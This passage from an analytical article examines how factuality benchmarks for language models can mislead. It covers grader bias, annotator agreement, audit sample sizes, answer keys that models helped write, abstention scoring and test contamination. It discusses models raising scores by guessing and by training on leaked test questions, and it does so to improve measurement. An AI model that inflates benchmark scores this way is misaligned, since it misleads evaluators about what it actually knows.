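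That divisor, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that does no better than chance, so a shared correction does the most damage when the grader is poor. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) simulated two models with a true gap of five points. When J was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, the gap estimated with a shared correction was less accurate than the gap in the raw grades.

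Fiedler also compared two real models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on the exam benchmark MMLU-Pro. On the biology questions, the grader Mistral Large had a J of 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. In one case, applying the shared correction ranked the worse model higher with high confidence. A grader that can see a reference answer should do much better, so the risk is probably smaller for SimpleQA. But SimpleQA has no published J for each model, and the models differ greatly in how they hedge and refuse, which Haas and colleagues found the grader scores inconsistently.

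The remedy is to mark a separate sample of responses by hand for each model. This loses much of the saving from a shared correction, at least until somebody has shown that the grader treats the models alike. Fiedler recommends reporting J for every model, the difference in J between models, and the uncertainty of that difference. A difference close to zero doesn't prove that a shared correction is safe, especially if the models are nearly tied.

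### Checking long answers

Long answers leave more room for grading errors, because an automatic checker can make mistakes when splitting the text into claims, searching for evidence or judging each claim. Suppose a biography correctly says a chemist was the first woman to win a prize after the war. If the checker shortens this to "she was the first woman to win the prize", it may mark a true statement as false.

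SAFE, an early system of this kind from Google, splits a response into single facts, rewrites each one so that it makes sense alone, and searches Google for evidence. Jerry Wei, Chengrun Yang and colleagues, who described it in *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024), compared its verdicts with human labels for about 16,000 facts. The two agreed 72% of the time. The researchers then examined 100 disagreements and sided with SAFE in 76. SAFE was also more than 20 times cheaper than the human raters.

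If SAFE and the human raters were right whenever they agreed, SAFE was wrong on about 7% of the facts and the raters on at least 21%. But both can make the same mistake, so SAFE's real error rate may be higher. The comparison was also uneven, because the human raters, who came from the biography study by Min and colleagues, checked claims against Wikipedia, while SAFE could search the whole web. The result shows that a cheap checker could compete with crowd workers in 2024, but it doesn't establish how accurate a checker is on today's models and topics.

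### Testing the fact-checkers

*ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) argues that splitting every sentence into claims introduces avoidable errors. Its system checks a simple sentence whole. In a sentence with a more complicated structure, it checks the links between pairs of people, places or things, and searches again only for the links it couldn't verify. To compare the system with other automatic checkers, Wang, Du and colleagues matched human-labelled claims from models' own answers to the sentences they came from, which gave them 5,020 labelled sentences from 380 responses. They report that their system had the best average score with five different underlying models.

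Checking whole sentences also changes what the score means. If a sentence contains two true claims and one false one, a claim-based score gives it two-thirds credit, while ElementCheck counts the whole sentence as refuted. The same biography can therefore score lower under ElementCheck even if both checkers are equally accurate.

Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, built a test from 1,913 claims in models' answers to questions about misleading posts on Japanese social media. For each claim, they recorded the date at which it should be judged, its importance to the question, and the sources that count as evidence. Other tests often leave these details open. To illustrate importance, if the question is whether calling an ambulance in Japan is free, "calling an ambulance is generally free" is a main claim, and "treatment at the hospital may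 cost money" is supplementary.

All six models tested were worse at checking main claims than supplementary ones. Only a quarter of the claims were main claims, so an overall score mostly reflects the less important ones. In each group, about 22% of the claims with a definite verdict were false, so the gap doesn't seem to come from how often the claims were false.

The checkers also did worse when they had to find the relevant passage in longer or multiple sources. When they had to choose the source themselves, the spread between the models tripled. A checker's accuracy when given the right passage is therefore a poor predictor of its accuracy in a system like SAFE, which has to find its own evidence.

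### The limit of a single grader

Adding questions to a test reduces most kinds of chance error, but it can't remove a grader's tendency to favour particular models. Anand calculates the limit this sets. If a grader is equally lenient towards all models, their scores rise together and the comparison stays fair. But if it is lenient only towards one model's style, that model keeps its unfair advantage however many questions are added.

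Let *V* be the variance in scores due to consistent differences between models, and *W* the variance due to graders favouring different models. With one grader and an unlimited number of questions, the reliability of the scores approaches

*V* / (*V* + *W*).

With a reliability of 1, other graders would reproduce the differences between models exactly. Researchers often treat 0.8 as acceptable. Averaging the scores of *k* graders replaces *W* with *W*/*k*, so adding graders raises the limit on reliability, which adding questions cannot do.

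Anand measured the limit on sets of open-ended prompts, with graders scoring the responses from 0 to 5. The study used 14 models, each with three prompt configurations, and up to nine graders, three of which were weak, outdated or duplicates.

| Prompts from | Limit, all nine graders | Limit, six current graders | Current graders needed for 0.8 with 30 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.60 | 0.80 | 5 |
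| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 3 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.79 | 0.92 | 1 |

The algebra shows that there is a limit, but its value depends on the graders and their instructions. When Anand replaced the general instructions with MT-Bench's own, which include a different scale and reference answers for some questions, the limit rose from 0.62 to 0.80 with the same eight graders. In a small experiment, asking the graders which of two responses was better raised it to 0.99, but they then favoured the first response by 8.6 percentage points.

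High reliability doesn't guarantee that the verdicts are right. On a set of human-rated summaries, going from one grader and 10 items to nine graders and 50 items raised reliability from 0.71 to 0.96, but the rank correlation with expert judgments rose only from 0.60 to 0.71.

### Which factuality tests does the limit affect?

None of Anand's prompt sets is a factuality benchmark, so the numbers don't carry over directly. The algebra applies to any test in which one language model grades the responses, including SimpleQA Verified, which uses GPT-4.1, and KoSimpleQA, which uses GPT-4o. The algebra doesn't apply to multiple-choice tests that a program marks by comparing letters.

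Graders should rarely disagree on the SimpleQA family, because they have reference answers and most responses are plain names or dates. But even small biases matter when models' scores are close. If a grader's bias varied between models with a standard deviation of one point, the gap between two models would have to exceed 2.8 points to be significant, however many questions the test had. On SimpleQA Verified, Gemini 2.5 Pro's 3.3-point lead over GPT-5 would be large enough, but GPT-5's 0.4-point lead over o3 would not.

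The problem is probably worse when a single automatic checker grades long answers without a reference answer, as in FActScore and SAFE. FACTS Grounding also lacks reference answers, but its original version averaged the scores of three graders from different companies (Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet), partly because models tend to favour their own responses. In Anand's data, this self-preference explained less than 5% of the variance from graders favouring different models, so the panel may help mainly by averaging out other biases. Choosing graders from different companies probably helps too. In a separate experiment with five openly available graders, those from different model families disagreed about twice as much as those from the same family.

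Researchers could measure how the choice of grader affects SimpleQA Verified results by regrading the stored responses with models from several companies and checking whether the gaps between the tested models change.

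## What human verification can and cannot establish

Developers check automatic graders against human judgments, and most estimates of how many reference answers are wrong also come from people. Benchmark papers often defend these judgments by reporting how often the annotators agreed. But if three annotators look up a composer's birth year on the same page, and the page is wrong, all three will agree on a false answer.

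### What agreement shows

For *ReFACT*, Wang, Preiß and colleagues (2025) took scientific answers from Reddit and had a language model insert errors. Annotators then judged whether to keep each altered answer, which had to be plausible but false. Three annotators judged the same 100 examples, and pairs of them agreed 72.56% of the time.

If each example had one correct verdict, keep or reject, then one annotator was wrong whenever two disagreed. The pairs disagreed on 27.4% of the examples, so the average annotator was wrong on at least 13.7%. The real figure could be much higher, because both annotators could be wrong when they agreed. Some agreement also happens by chance. Two annotators who each kept 57% of the examples at random, about the share that passed in the final batch, would agree 51% of the time.

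Agreement can also rise without a gain in accuracy. Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, had two experts judge whether short texts were consistent with their source documents. The experts agreed on 75.7% of examples when working separately and on 93.2% after discussing their differences. The discussion may have corrected mistakes, or the more confident expert may have prevailed. In a pilot study of research reports, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, noticed that second annotators whose speciality differed even slightly from the topic often deferred to the first.

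Agreement between annotators is better evidence against some kinds of mistake than others. Two annotators who are each wrong on 10% of yes-or-no questions, independently of each other, will agree on the wrong answer only 1% of the time. They will agree on a wrong name or date even less often, because both would have to give the same wrong answer. Agreement on a short factual answer is therefore good evidence that neither annotator misread the source page, but no evidence that the page is correct.

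Independent verification takes a second person who hasn't seen the first person's answer, and a second source that didn't get its information from the first. A baptism register and a letter from the time would count as two sources for a composer's birth year, but two websites that copied the same Wikipedia article would count as one.

*ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026) is a benchmark of 9,045 questions whose answers are lists, such as the Bruno Mars songs nominated for a particular choreography award. One of 44 annotators wrote each question, a second checked it, and further reviewers verified the corrections. Of about 10,000 questions submitted, 768 had inaccurate data and 532 had missing items, and the reviewers fixed or discarded them. But everyone who checked a question compared its answer with the same Wikipedia table. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran acknowledge that if the table omits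 a valid item, a model that names it will lose points.

### SimpleQA's third trainer

SimpleQA required two trainers to agree on every answer. As a final check, OpenAI had a third trainer answer a random sample of 1,000 questions. The third trainer's answers matched the agreed ones 94.4% of the time, which left 56 disagreements. OpenAI's researchers inspected these by hand and attributed half to mistakes by the third trainer or the grader. The other 28 came from real faults, such as ambiguous questions or conflicting websites. These made up 2.8% of the sample, so OpenAI estimated the benchmark's error rate at about 3%.

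A different random sample would have contained a slightly different number of faults. For rare faults, the usual margin of 1.96 standard errors on either side works poorly, so researchers often use the Wilson interval instead. With a rate *p* in a sample of *n*, and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it runs between

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

For 28 faults in 1,000 questions, the interval is about 1.9% to 4.0%, or 84 to 174 faulty questions in the whole benchmark. Haas and colleagues later removed 145 faulty questions from a subset of only 1,218, which is hard to reconcile with even the top of that range.

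The interval also leaves out two kinds of uncertainty. First, the researchers may have wrongly blamed the third trainer or the grader for some disagreements. If they did so in ten of the 28 cases, the rate would be 3.8%. Second, the estimate assumes that the 944 matching answers were all correct. SimpleQA relies heavily on Wikipedia, so all three trainers will often have read the same article and could share its errors. If 2% of the matching answers were false, there would be 19 more faults, and the true rate in the sample would be 4.7%, above the top of the interval. Checking more questions in the same way would narrow the interval but wouldn't find these errors.

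### Random and targeted audits

Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran also measured how many faulty questions remained after review. In a random sample of 481 questions across all topics and question types, they found eight faulty ones (1.7%, with an interval of 0.8% to 3.2%), most of which had ambiguous wording. This rate is lower than SimpleQA's 2.8%, but the difference is about 1.5 standard errors, so it could be due to chance. The two checks also measured different things, because ListQA's auditors again used the original Wikipedia table.

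A targeted audit checks the questions that are likely to contain errors. In *MMLongBench-Doc-V2*, Mingtian Zhang (2026) corrected 106 entries in a benchmark of 1,082 questions about long PDF documents by examining questions where one system's confident answer had been marked wrong. In one, the reference answer for the change in Amazon's allowance for returned goods was 60.3%, but the allowance had fallen from 156 to 62, so the answer needed a minus sign. Another question asked for a financial ratio of the packaging company Amcor, although the document was a filing by the retailer Best Buy.

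If these corrections are right, at least 9.8% of the original entries needed correcting. The true share may be higher because the audit skipped questions where the system gave the same wrong answer as the annotators. Mingtian Zhang says that the overall error rate "remains unmeasured" and that measuring it would take a uniform random audit.

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, 30 of them faulty, and a strong model gets 100 marked wrong, including 25 of the faulty ones. An auditor who checks those 100 finds 25 faults, while one who checks 100 random questions finds about three. The targeted audit is the better way to repair the benchmark, but an auditor who checks only the questions marked wrong can't tell whether the other 900 contain five faults or 50.

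Combining the two methods solves this. The auditor checks all 100 questions the model failed, then a random 300 of the other 900. If two of the 300 are faulty, there are probably about six among the 900. Adding the 25 found among the failed questions gives an estimate of 31 faults, or 3.1%, with an interval of roughly 2.7% to 4.7%. This takes 400 checks and also finds most of the faults.

### How many questions to check

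An auditor who finds no faults in a random sample of questions hasn't shown that the benchmark has none. The table gives the number of questions the auditor must check, without finding a fault, before the upper limit of the Wilson interval for the fault rate falls below 1% or 3%.

| Faults found | Checks needed to show a rate below 1% | Checks needed to show a rate below 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 381 | 125 |
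| 1 | 563 | 185 |
| 2 | 726 | 239 |
| 5 | 1,166 | 386 |
| 10 | 1,836 | 609 |

ListQA's audit fell just short of showing a rate below 3%. With eight faults, it would have needed 522 questions, and it had 481.

Some audits are far smaller. *Symbolic Augmentation Closes a Canonical-Equivalence Blind Spot in Neural Fact-Checkers* (Genpei Zhang, 2026) introduces a test of 1,500 items about errors in scientific quantities, such as a summary that turns 12 nanomolar into 12 milligrams per millilitre. Two language models labelled the items, and a third party settled disagreements. The two models' agreement was high, at 0.88 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A human check of 50 items agreed with 47 of the labels (94%). The confidence interval for the rate of disagreement runs from 2% to 16%, so the check could not distinguish a very accurate answer key from a rather poor one.

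Someone planning an audit also has to allow for a sample that contains unusually many faults by chance. If the true fault rate is 0.5%, an audit needs about 2,500 questions for an 80% chance of showing that the rate is below 1%. If the true rate is 1.5%, an audit needs about 800 questions for the same chance of showing that it is below 3%. Small benchmarks need fewer checks, because a large sample leaves few questions unexamined. In a benchmark of 1,000 questions, the first audit would need about 700 instead of 2,500, so the designer might as well check all 1,000.

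### How well experts do on hard material

All of this assumes that auditors recognise a fault when they see it. That is reasonable for the name of a prize-winner, but much less safe for a claim in a scientific report, which can take hours to check and requires knowledge of the field.

Huang and colleagues tested how well experts could verify claims in "deep research reports", which AI systems write after searching the literature. They recruited PhD students who had published in fields such as control theory and public health. The students wrote research questions in their own areas, AI systems produced reports on those questions, and each student picked the three reports they felt most confident about verifying. A quarter of the claims they then checked were hidden tests with known answers, mostly sentences in which the researchers had planted an error. For example, the researchers changed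 the share of bacterial cells carrying a resistance gene from about one in 1,000 to one in 300. The students knew there were hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them.

Working alone, the students judged 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. This score can't be applied directly to ordinary claims, because 120 of the 143 hidden claims contained planted errors, while only about 27% of ordinary claims were unsupported. Rejecting every hidden claim would have scored 84%. If the students correctly accepted 95% of the true hidden claims, they caught only about 54% of the planted errors. At those same rates, they would judge about 84% of ordinary claims correctly.

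For an audit, the share of errors caught matters more than overall accuracy. If auditors report a fault rate of 3% but catch only 54% of planted faults, the true rate is closer to 5.6%, assuming that real faults are as hard to spot as planted ones and that the auditors raise no false alarms. Few benchmarks plant errors to measure this, although planting an error in a true sentence takes much less work than verifying an unfamiliar one.

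Specialised datasets can have very high rates of annotation error. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) describes a human review of two datasets that test how well models translate English sentences into formal logic. About 42% of the 375 items reviewed contained annotation errors, and leading models' accuracy rose by 11 to 23 points on the corrected versions. These datasets don't test factual recall, but they show that a widely used test can contain many wrong answers.

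### The case for models as checkers

The students in Huang and colleagues' study did much better with help from AI systems. In three further rounds, they saw a system's verdict and reasons for each claim, then decided whether to change their own verdict. Their accuracy on the hidden claims rose to 80.4%, then 85.3%, then 90.9% as the systems became more capable.

| Expert's first verdict | AI system's verdict | Share of hidden claims | Expert right after review |
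|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 44.8% | 100% |
| Right | Wrong | 16.1% | 83% |
| Wrong | Right | 28.0% | 80% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 11.2% | 0% |

The students usually accepted good corrections and resisted bad ones, so together they did better than the students alone (60.8%) or the system alone (72.8%). But when both were wrong, nobody found the mistake, just as three annotators can't correct an error in a page they all trust. Some of the improvement may also have come from looking at the same claims again, since the design doesn't separate the effect of a second look from the effect of the system's help.

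The extra rounds took fairly little expert time. The first, unassisted round accounted for about two-thirds of the time the experts spent on the test claims. The whole project took more than 400 expert-hours.

Models can also help people find errors in older datasets. Nahum and colleagues combined the verdicts of four language models on samples from four datasets and had experts re-examine the labels that the models disputed. Between 6% and 21% of the labels in each sample were wrong. When the models' confidence exceeded 95%, over two-thirds of the disputed labels were human errors, so auditors with little time could start with those. In *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025), human annotators reviewed possible errors that a model had flagged in a set of summaries. The number of recorded errors rose 31%, from 1,627 to 2,131, although the annotators couldn't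 always decide whether a flagged error was real.

None of this justifies letting models correct the labels alone. In *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), reviewers who didn't know the source of each annotation judged only 49.5% of the models' annotations fully correct. The models often flagged harmless details such as rounded numbers. Newer models are probably better, but the studies above got good results because a person decided which suggestions to accept.

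### When the tested model helps write the answer key

The main objection to this method is that it can favour the models that do the checking, even if the human auditors make no mistakes. Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions, 100 of them with false reference answers, and models A and B are equally accurate. Each model answers 80 of those 100 questions correctly, and both are right on 64 of them. At first, each model matches 20 of the false reference answers, so neither has an advantage.

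Now the auditors review every reference answer that A disputes. They correct 80, and 20 remain false.

| Reference answers reviewed | Corrected | A's matches on the 100 questions | B's matches on the 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Those A disputes | 80 | 100 | 68 |
| Those A or B disputes | 96 | 84 | 84 |

After the one-sided review, model A matches all 100 answers, including the 20 false ones on which it made the same mistake as the annotators. It leads model B by 3.2 points on the whole test even though the models are equally good. Reviewing both models' objections removes this lead.

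The way labels were chosen for re-examination may similarly have affected Nahum and colleagues' rankings. On the corrected labels, GPT-4 rose from third place to first, while DeBERTa-v3, a much smaller model, fell from second to eighth. GPT-4 was one of the four models whose combined verdict determined which labels the experts re-examined. The experts saw neither the original label nor the models' verdict, so they had no obvious way to favour GPT-4. But they could only change a label to match that verdict. DeBERTa-v3 may also have fallen because it had trained on the same datasets and learned the annotators' mistakes. Re-examining a random sample of the undisputed labels would help show how much each explanation contributes.

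Audits of disputed labels can also exaggerate how often a checking system is right. Huang and colleagues ran their checking system on 200 labels from ExpertQA, a set of expert-written questions, and it disputed 90. Experts re-examined 30 of those disputes without seeing either verdict and agreed with the system in 28. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims, the system disputed 29 of 188 labels. In 12 of those cases the dataset's evidence didn't support its own label, and in seven the experts couldn't decide. In the remaining ten, they preferred the system's reasoning only four times. Huang and colleagues still estimate the system's accuracy on SciFact at 94.7%. That figure counts all 12 poorly supported labels as successes for the system, even though a label can be true when the evidence cited for it is weak.

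Their system also helped build the benchmark, supplying the suggestions in the last two rounds of expert review. It then came first on that benchmark, scoring 83.4% with GPT-4.1 as its underlying model, against 69.1% for the best rival. There is some evidence that the lead is real, since no rival did better on the hidden claims, whose answers the system hadn't influenced. For future updates, they plan to have experts audit the labels again whenever accumulated changes exceed 5% of the verdicts, and to use the hidden claims to check whether the quality of the answer key is falling.

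The risk of rewarding a model for repeating labelling mistakes is greatest when models write nearly the whole answer key. On Genpei Zhang's test, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 97.3%, while the human checker agreed with 94% of the 50 labels checked. With so few checks, the difference could be due to chance. But if 6% of all the labels are wrong, a model can score 97% only by repeating some of the labelling models' mistakes.

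### What a benchmark should publish

Readers need to know how many people checked the answers, what they knew about the subject, whether they had seen the earlier answers, and whether a model suggested any changes. If one did, readers also need to know which model, because they should treat its score on the benchmark with more caution.

The designers should also list the sources the checkers used for each question. ListQA does this by giving the address of every Wikipedia table, so anyone can compare a table with an outside source. A statement that three people approved each answer is much weaker evidence if readers don't know whether all three used the same page.

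Along with the residual error rate, the designers should report how many questions they checked, how they chose them, how many were faulty and the resulting uncertainty interval. They should take the sample after the last round of selection, because discarding easy questions raises the share of faulty ones among those that remain. If they planted errors, they should report how many the auditors caught. If they audited only suspicious questions, they should say that the overall error rate is unknown, as Mingtian Zhang does.

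Disputes need a public record, because a correction can itself be wrong. Mingtian Zhang published the original entry, the correction and the reason for nearly all 106 changes, along with the original file. In one question, a company's "total debt" could include or exclude leases. The first correction defined it as all debt plus all lease liabilities, but this made it unclear whether to include some short-term borrowing mentioned only in a note. The final version names the exact lines of the balance sheet. Another question's reference answer stayed "none" through two rounds of review before an automated check found one matching item in the document.

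The record should include disputes that nobody could settle. MMLongBench-Doc-V2 has about 95, where a capable system disagreed with the reference answer but Mingtian Zhang couldn't prove the reference wrong. They make up almost 9% of the questions, so if the system was right in all of them, its score should be nearly nine points higher.

Every correction creates a new version of the test. Developers should name the version they used and keep the models' responses so that they can grade old and new models against the same answer key.

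## Whether a higher score means better factuality

A new model can outscore an old one without having more factual knowledge, even if the benchmark is hard, its reference answers are right, its grader makes no mistakes, and the gap is larger than chance can explain. The new model may have looked the answers up, guessed where the old model declined to answer, or seen the questions in training. It may also have improved only on the kind of question the benchmark contains.

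### Looking the answers up

Haas and colleagues found that models with search tools answer nearly every SimpleQA Verified question correctly, regardless of what they remember. Even occasional searching can raise the score noticeably. Suppose a model remembers the answers to 50% of the questions and gets 98% right when it searches. If a new version searches on one question in ten, its score rises from 50% to 54.8%, even though its memory hasn't changed.

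Users do get more right answers when a new version of a model adds a search tool. But the higher score doesn't show better recall, and it isn't comparable with the score of a rival that had no search tool. Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025) explains that its search test gives every model the same tool, so a model can't score higher because its company has a better search engine.

An evaluator who runs a model on their own computers can disconnect it from the internet so that it can't look up answers. If the model runs on a company's servers, the evaluator can test whether it is searching by asking about facts that appeared only after its training ended. Very obscure facts can serve as a similar test. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested 201 models on questions in seven tiers of obscurity. One question in the hardest tier asks what the Bolshaya Khopa, a river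 in northern Russia, flows into (the Soyana). No model got more than about 28% of that tier right, and Li takes this as a sign that none of them was looking up the answers.

Reasoning before answering can also change a score without adding any knowledge. Li compared 30 models with and without reasoning, and 18 scored higher with it. The average change was 2.3 points, but changes ranged from a loss of 11.0 points to a gain of 17.3. The benefit was greatest on moderately hard questions and disappeared on the hardest ones, which suggests that reasoning helps a model retrieve facts it has stored. A fair comparison of two versions should therefore use the same reasoning setting for both, or report scores with and without reasoning.

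### Answering more often

Suppose the old version of a model answers 60 of 100 questions, 50 of them correctly, and declines the other 40. The new version has no more knowledge, but it guesses on those 40 and gets 5 right.

| Per 100 questions | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50 | 55 |
| Incorrect | 10 | 45 |
| Not attempted | 40 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 50% | 55% |
| Accuracy when attempted | 83.3% | 55% |
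| F1 | 62.5% | 55% |

A company that publishes only accuracy can report a five-point gain even though the model now gives 45 false answers instead of 10. F1 falls in this example because only 5 of the 40 guesses were right. If 13 had been right, F1 would have risen slightly, to 63%, even though false answers would have increased from 10 to 37.

Willingness to answer also explains much of the gap in F1 scores between some real models. On SimpleQA Verified, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were similarly accurate on the questions they attempted (54.1% and 55.9%). But Claude answered only 35.5% of the questions and Gemini answered 98.9%, so their F1 scores were 28.3% and 55.6%. Per 100 questions, Claude gave about 16 false answers and Gemini about 44.

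This doesn't mean that the two models have equal factual knowledge. Claude presumably declined the questions where its confidence was lowest, so it would probably do worse on those than on the ones it answered. If it guessed on all the declined questions and got a quarter right, its F1 would rise from 28.3% to about 35%, still far below Gemini's, and its false answers would roughly quadruple.

Deducting one point for each wrong answer narrows Gemini's lead over Claude to about 9 points. Claude overtakes Gemini only if the penalty exceeds about 1.3 points, and at that penalty both have negative scores, so a model that never answered would beat them. Gemini and Claude might have declined to answer more often if the prompt had mentioned the penalty.

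A new model can also look less knowledgeable than its predecessor because it refuses more questions. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51.1% on Li's questions, while the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6%. In the fifth tier, Sonnet 4 refused 85% of the questions and 3.7 Sonnet refused 15%. Li thinks refusals explain most of the difference, although we can't tell from the scores whether Sonnet 4 still knew the answers.

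An evaluator can check whether a higher score reflects more knowledge by running the old and new versions of a model twice each, once with permission to decline and once with an instruction to answer every question. If the new version scores higher only in the first run, it declines less often. If it also scores higher in the second, it probably has more factual knowledge. Some models may decline even when told to answer, so the evaluator should report the number of refusals in both runs.

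### Why accuracy rewards guessing

"Why Language Models Hallucinate", a paper by Adam Kalai and three co-authors published by OpenAI, argues that benchmarks help cause the false answers they count. The argument starts with the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern. A model can't work out one person's birthday from other people's, so it has little basis for a correct answer if it has seen that birthday only once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, the theory predicts that the model will give false answers about at least 20% of birthdays.

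Later training could teach the model to admit that it doesn't know. But when a benchmark counts only right answers, guessing a birthday raises the model's expected score, even with a one-in-365 chance of being right. Kalai and his co-authors found that nine of ten popular benchmarks gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its marking scheme suggested that "I don't know" could score lower than a fair answer containing false claims.

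They therefore doubt that more hallucination benchmarks will help much while developers compete on other tests that reward guessing. They want the established tests to state a confidence threshold *t* in each question's instructions and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. The expected score of an answer with probability *p* of being right is then

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*. A threshold of 50% means a penalty of one point, and 90% means nine points. (The paper gives a penalty of two points for 75%, but its own formula gives three.)

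If the instructions don't state the confidence threshold for answering, a model can't adapt to the penalty for mistakes, so a heavier penalty favors more cautious models. Stating the threshold lets the same model adjust how readily it answers. An evaluator can then raise the threshold from 50% to 90% and check whether the model declines more often and makes fewer mistakes.

### How much does the scoring explain?

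The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but it doesn't show how strongly developers respond to the incentive. Models do respond to rewards in training. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), a moderate reward for saying "I don't know" substantially reduced wrong answers without severely reducing accuracy, particularly in larger models. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) extends the argument to reward models, which score answers during training. If a reward model gives confident, detailed answers higher scores, training will encourage confident fabrication regardless of how public benchmarks score answers.

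Yet some developers have made cautious models even though benchmarks reward guessing. Li took the questions in the three hardest tiers that each model failed to answer correctly, and measured how often the model gave a wrong answer instead of refusing. The figure was 98–99% for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, but only 3–4% for the small versions of GPT-5, and it averaged 11% for Anthropic's Claude models. Caution may still put a developer at a commercial disadvantage, since a cautious model looks worse in an accuracy table.

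A penalty also can't prevent errors that the model is confident in. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that wrong answers can come from repeating common misconceptions as well as from random guessing. If a model is 95% confident in a false date that appeared often in its training data, it will give that date even when a wrong answer loses nine points.

Li argues for leaving out the penalty for wrong answers when the aim is to measure knowledge. Varying the penalty from zero to two points hardly changed how well scores tracked model size, but it changed the estimated sizes of individual models by a factor of two or three, and a heavier penalty favoured models that refuse over those that guess. Li therefore preferred a score with no penalty to adjust. But this treats a refusal as ignorance. A quarter of the questions, those about computer scientists, invite the model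 to say if it doesn't know the person, and a model that does so loses the chance of a lucky guess.

The right scoring rule depends on the claim the score is meant to support. To measure which facts a model has stored, evaluators should make it answer every question and ignore the penalty for wrong answers. If they are deciding whether to trust its answers, they need to know how often it is wrong and when it declines to answer.

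### AA-Omniscience

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating et al., 2025) describes how Artificial Analysis built its benchmark, which deducts a point for each wrong answer. Its 6,000 questions cover 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. An AI agent writes the questions from authoritative sources and revises or removes bad ones, including those that test knowledge of a document instead of its subject. For example, it removed a question about when the Python 3.13 documentation was last modified.

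The models have no tools. They are told that declining is better than giving a wrong answer and that they should answer only if they are confident. The instructions, as the paper describes them, don't include a numerical threshold, so they are less explicit than the ones OpenAI recommends. An answer that is right but too vague, such as 25 when the reference answer is 24.8, scores zero, as does declining. The index is the number of correct answers minus the number of wrong ones, as a percentage of all questions, so it runs from −100 to 100.

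When the benchmark launched, the penalty for wrong answers changed the order of the models considerably. Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, at 39%, but Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest index, 4.8, with an accuracy of 36%. The published rates imply that GPT-5 gave about 49 wrong answers per 100 questions and Claude 4.1 Opus about 31, so GPT-5's index was about −10. The much smaller Claude 4.5 Haiku answered only 16% correctly, but it gave so few wrong answers that its index was about −6, higher than GPT-5's. This ranking is sensible for someone who needs to trust each answer, but it is a poor guide to which model knows more.

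Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model that declined every question would score 0 on the index and rank fourth out of 36. GPT-5 could have gained ten points this way. A higher index can therefore be as ambiguous as higher accuracy. To tell whether a new version has learned more or become more cautious, readers need the number of correct, partly correct, wrong and declined answers as well as the index.

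### Test questions in the training data

Contamination is harder to define for a recall test than for a reasoning test. A model trained on a leaked maths problem can repeat the answer without being able to do the maths. If SimpleQA's question about the 2010 Frank Rosenblatt Award leaks, the model learns that Michio Sugeno won, a true fact it can tell users. But the benchmark uses a few thousand facts to estimate how well the model knows millions of others, and leaked questions can make that estimate too high.

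Suppose a model correctly answers half of all questions about facts as obscure as those in a test, and its successor has also memorised the answers to a tenth of the test questions. The successor scores 55% instead of 50%, but it will still be right only half the time on other equally obscure facts.

There is some evidence of contamination in factual question sets. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (2025) used a check that hides one option of a multiple-choice question and asks the model to fill it in. A model that reproduces the missing text has probably seen the question before. The check flagged Google's gemma-7b on TruthfulQA, which tests for common false beliefs. It flagged Qwen2.5-3B on two other benchmarks but not on TruthfulQA. The check can't be used on SimpleQA, which has no answer options.

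Another way to check for contamination is to search the training data. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) searched large collections of web text for benchmark questions, and most of the contaminated entries it found included both the question and the answer. Very short questions sometimes matched unrelated documents, so a search could wrongly flag short factual questions as contaminated. Outsiders also can't search the training data of most commercial models.

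Removing exact copies of a benchmark from the training data doesn't keep all of its answers out. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues that paraphrases, online discussions and text generated by other models can still contain them. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which a fairly small model matched GPT-4's scores after overfitting to leaked tests, and simple paraphrasing got past the usual filters.

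Training on benchmark questions can raise scores substantially. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), a model trained on three copies of six reasoning benchmarks scored 10.8 points higher on average than one trained on a similar amount of clean data. But these benchmarks required reasoning, so the increase may be different for benchmarks that test recall. Short facts might be easier to memorise than solutions to maths problems, or a model might need to see them more often.

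Li provides indirect evidence on whether developers have increasingly trained on leaked copies of SimpleQA. If they had, newer models should have clearly outscored older ones of the same size. Li compared developers' published scores for ten open-weight models and found that, among models of the same size, scores rose by only 0.03 points per month, or about half a point over a year and a half. This is mildly reassuring, but ten models are too few to rule out a modest effect, and the leading commercial models were not among them.

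### New questions about equally obscure facts

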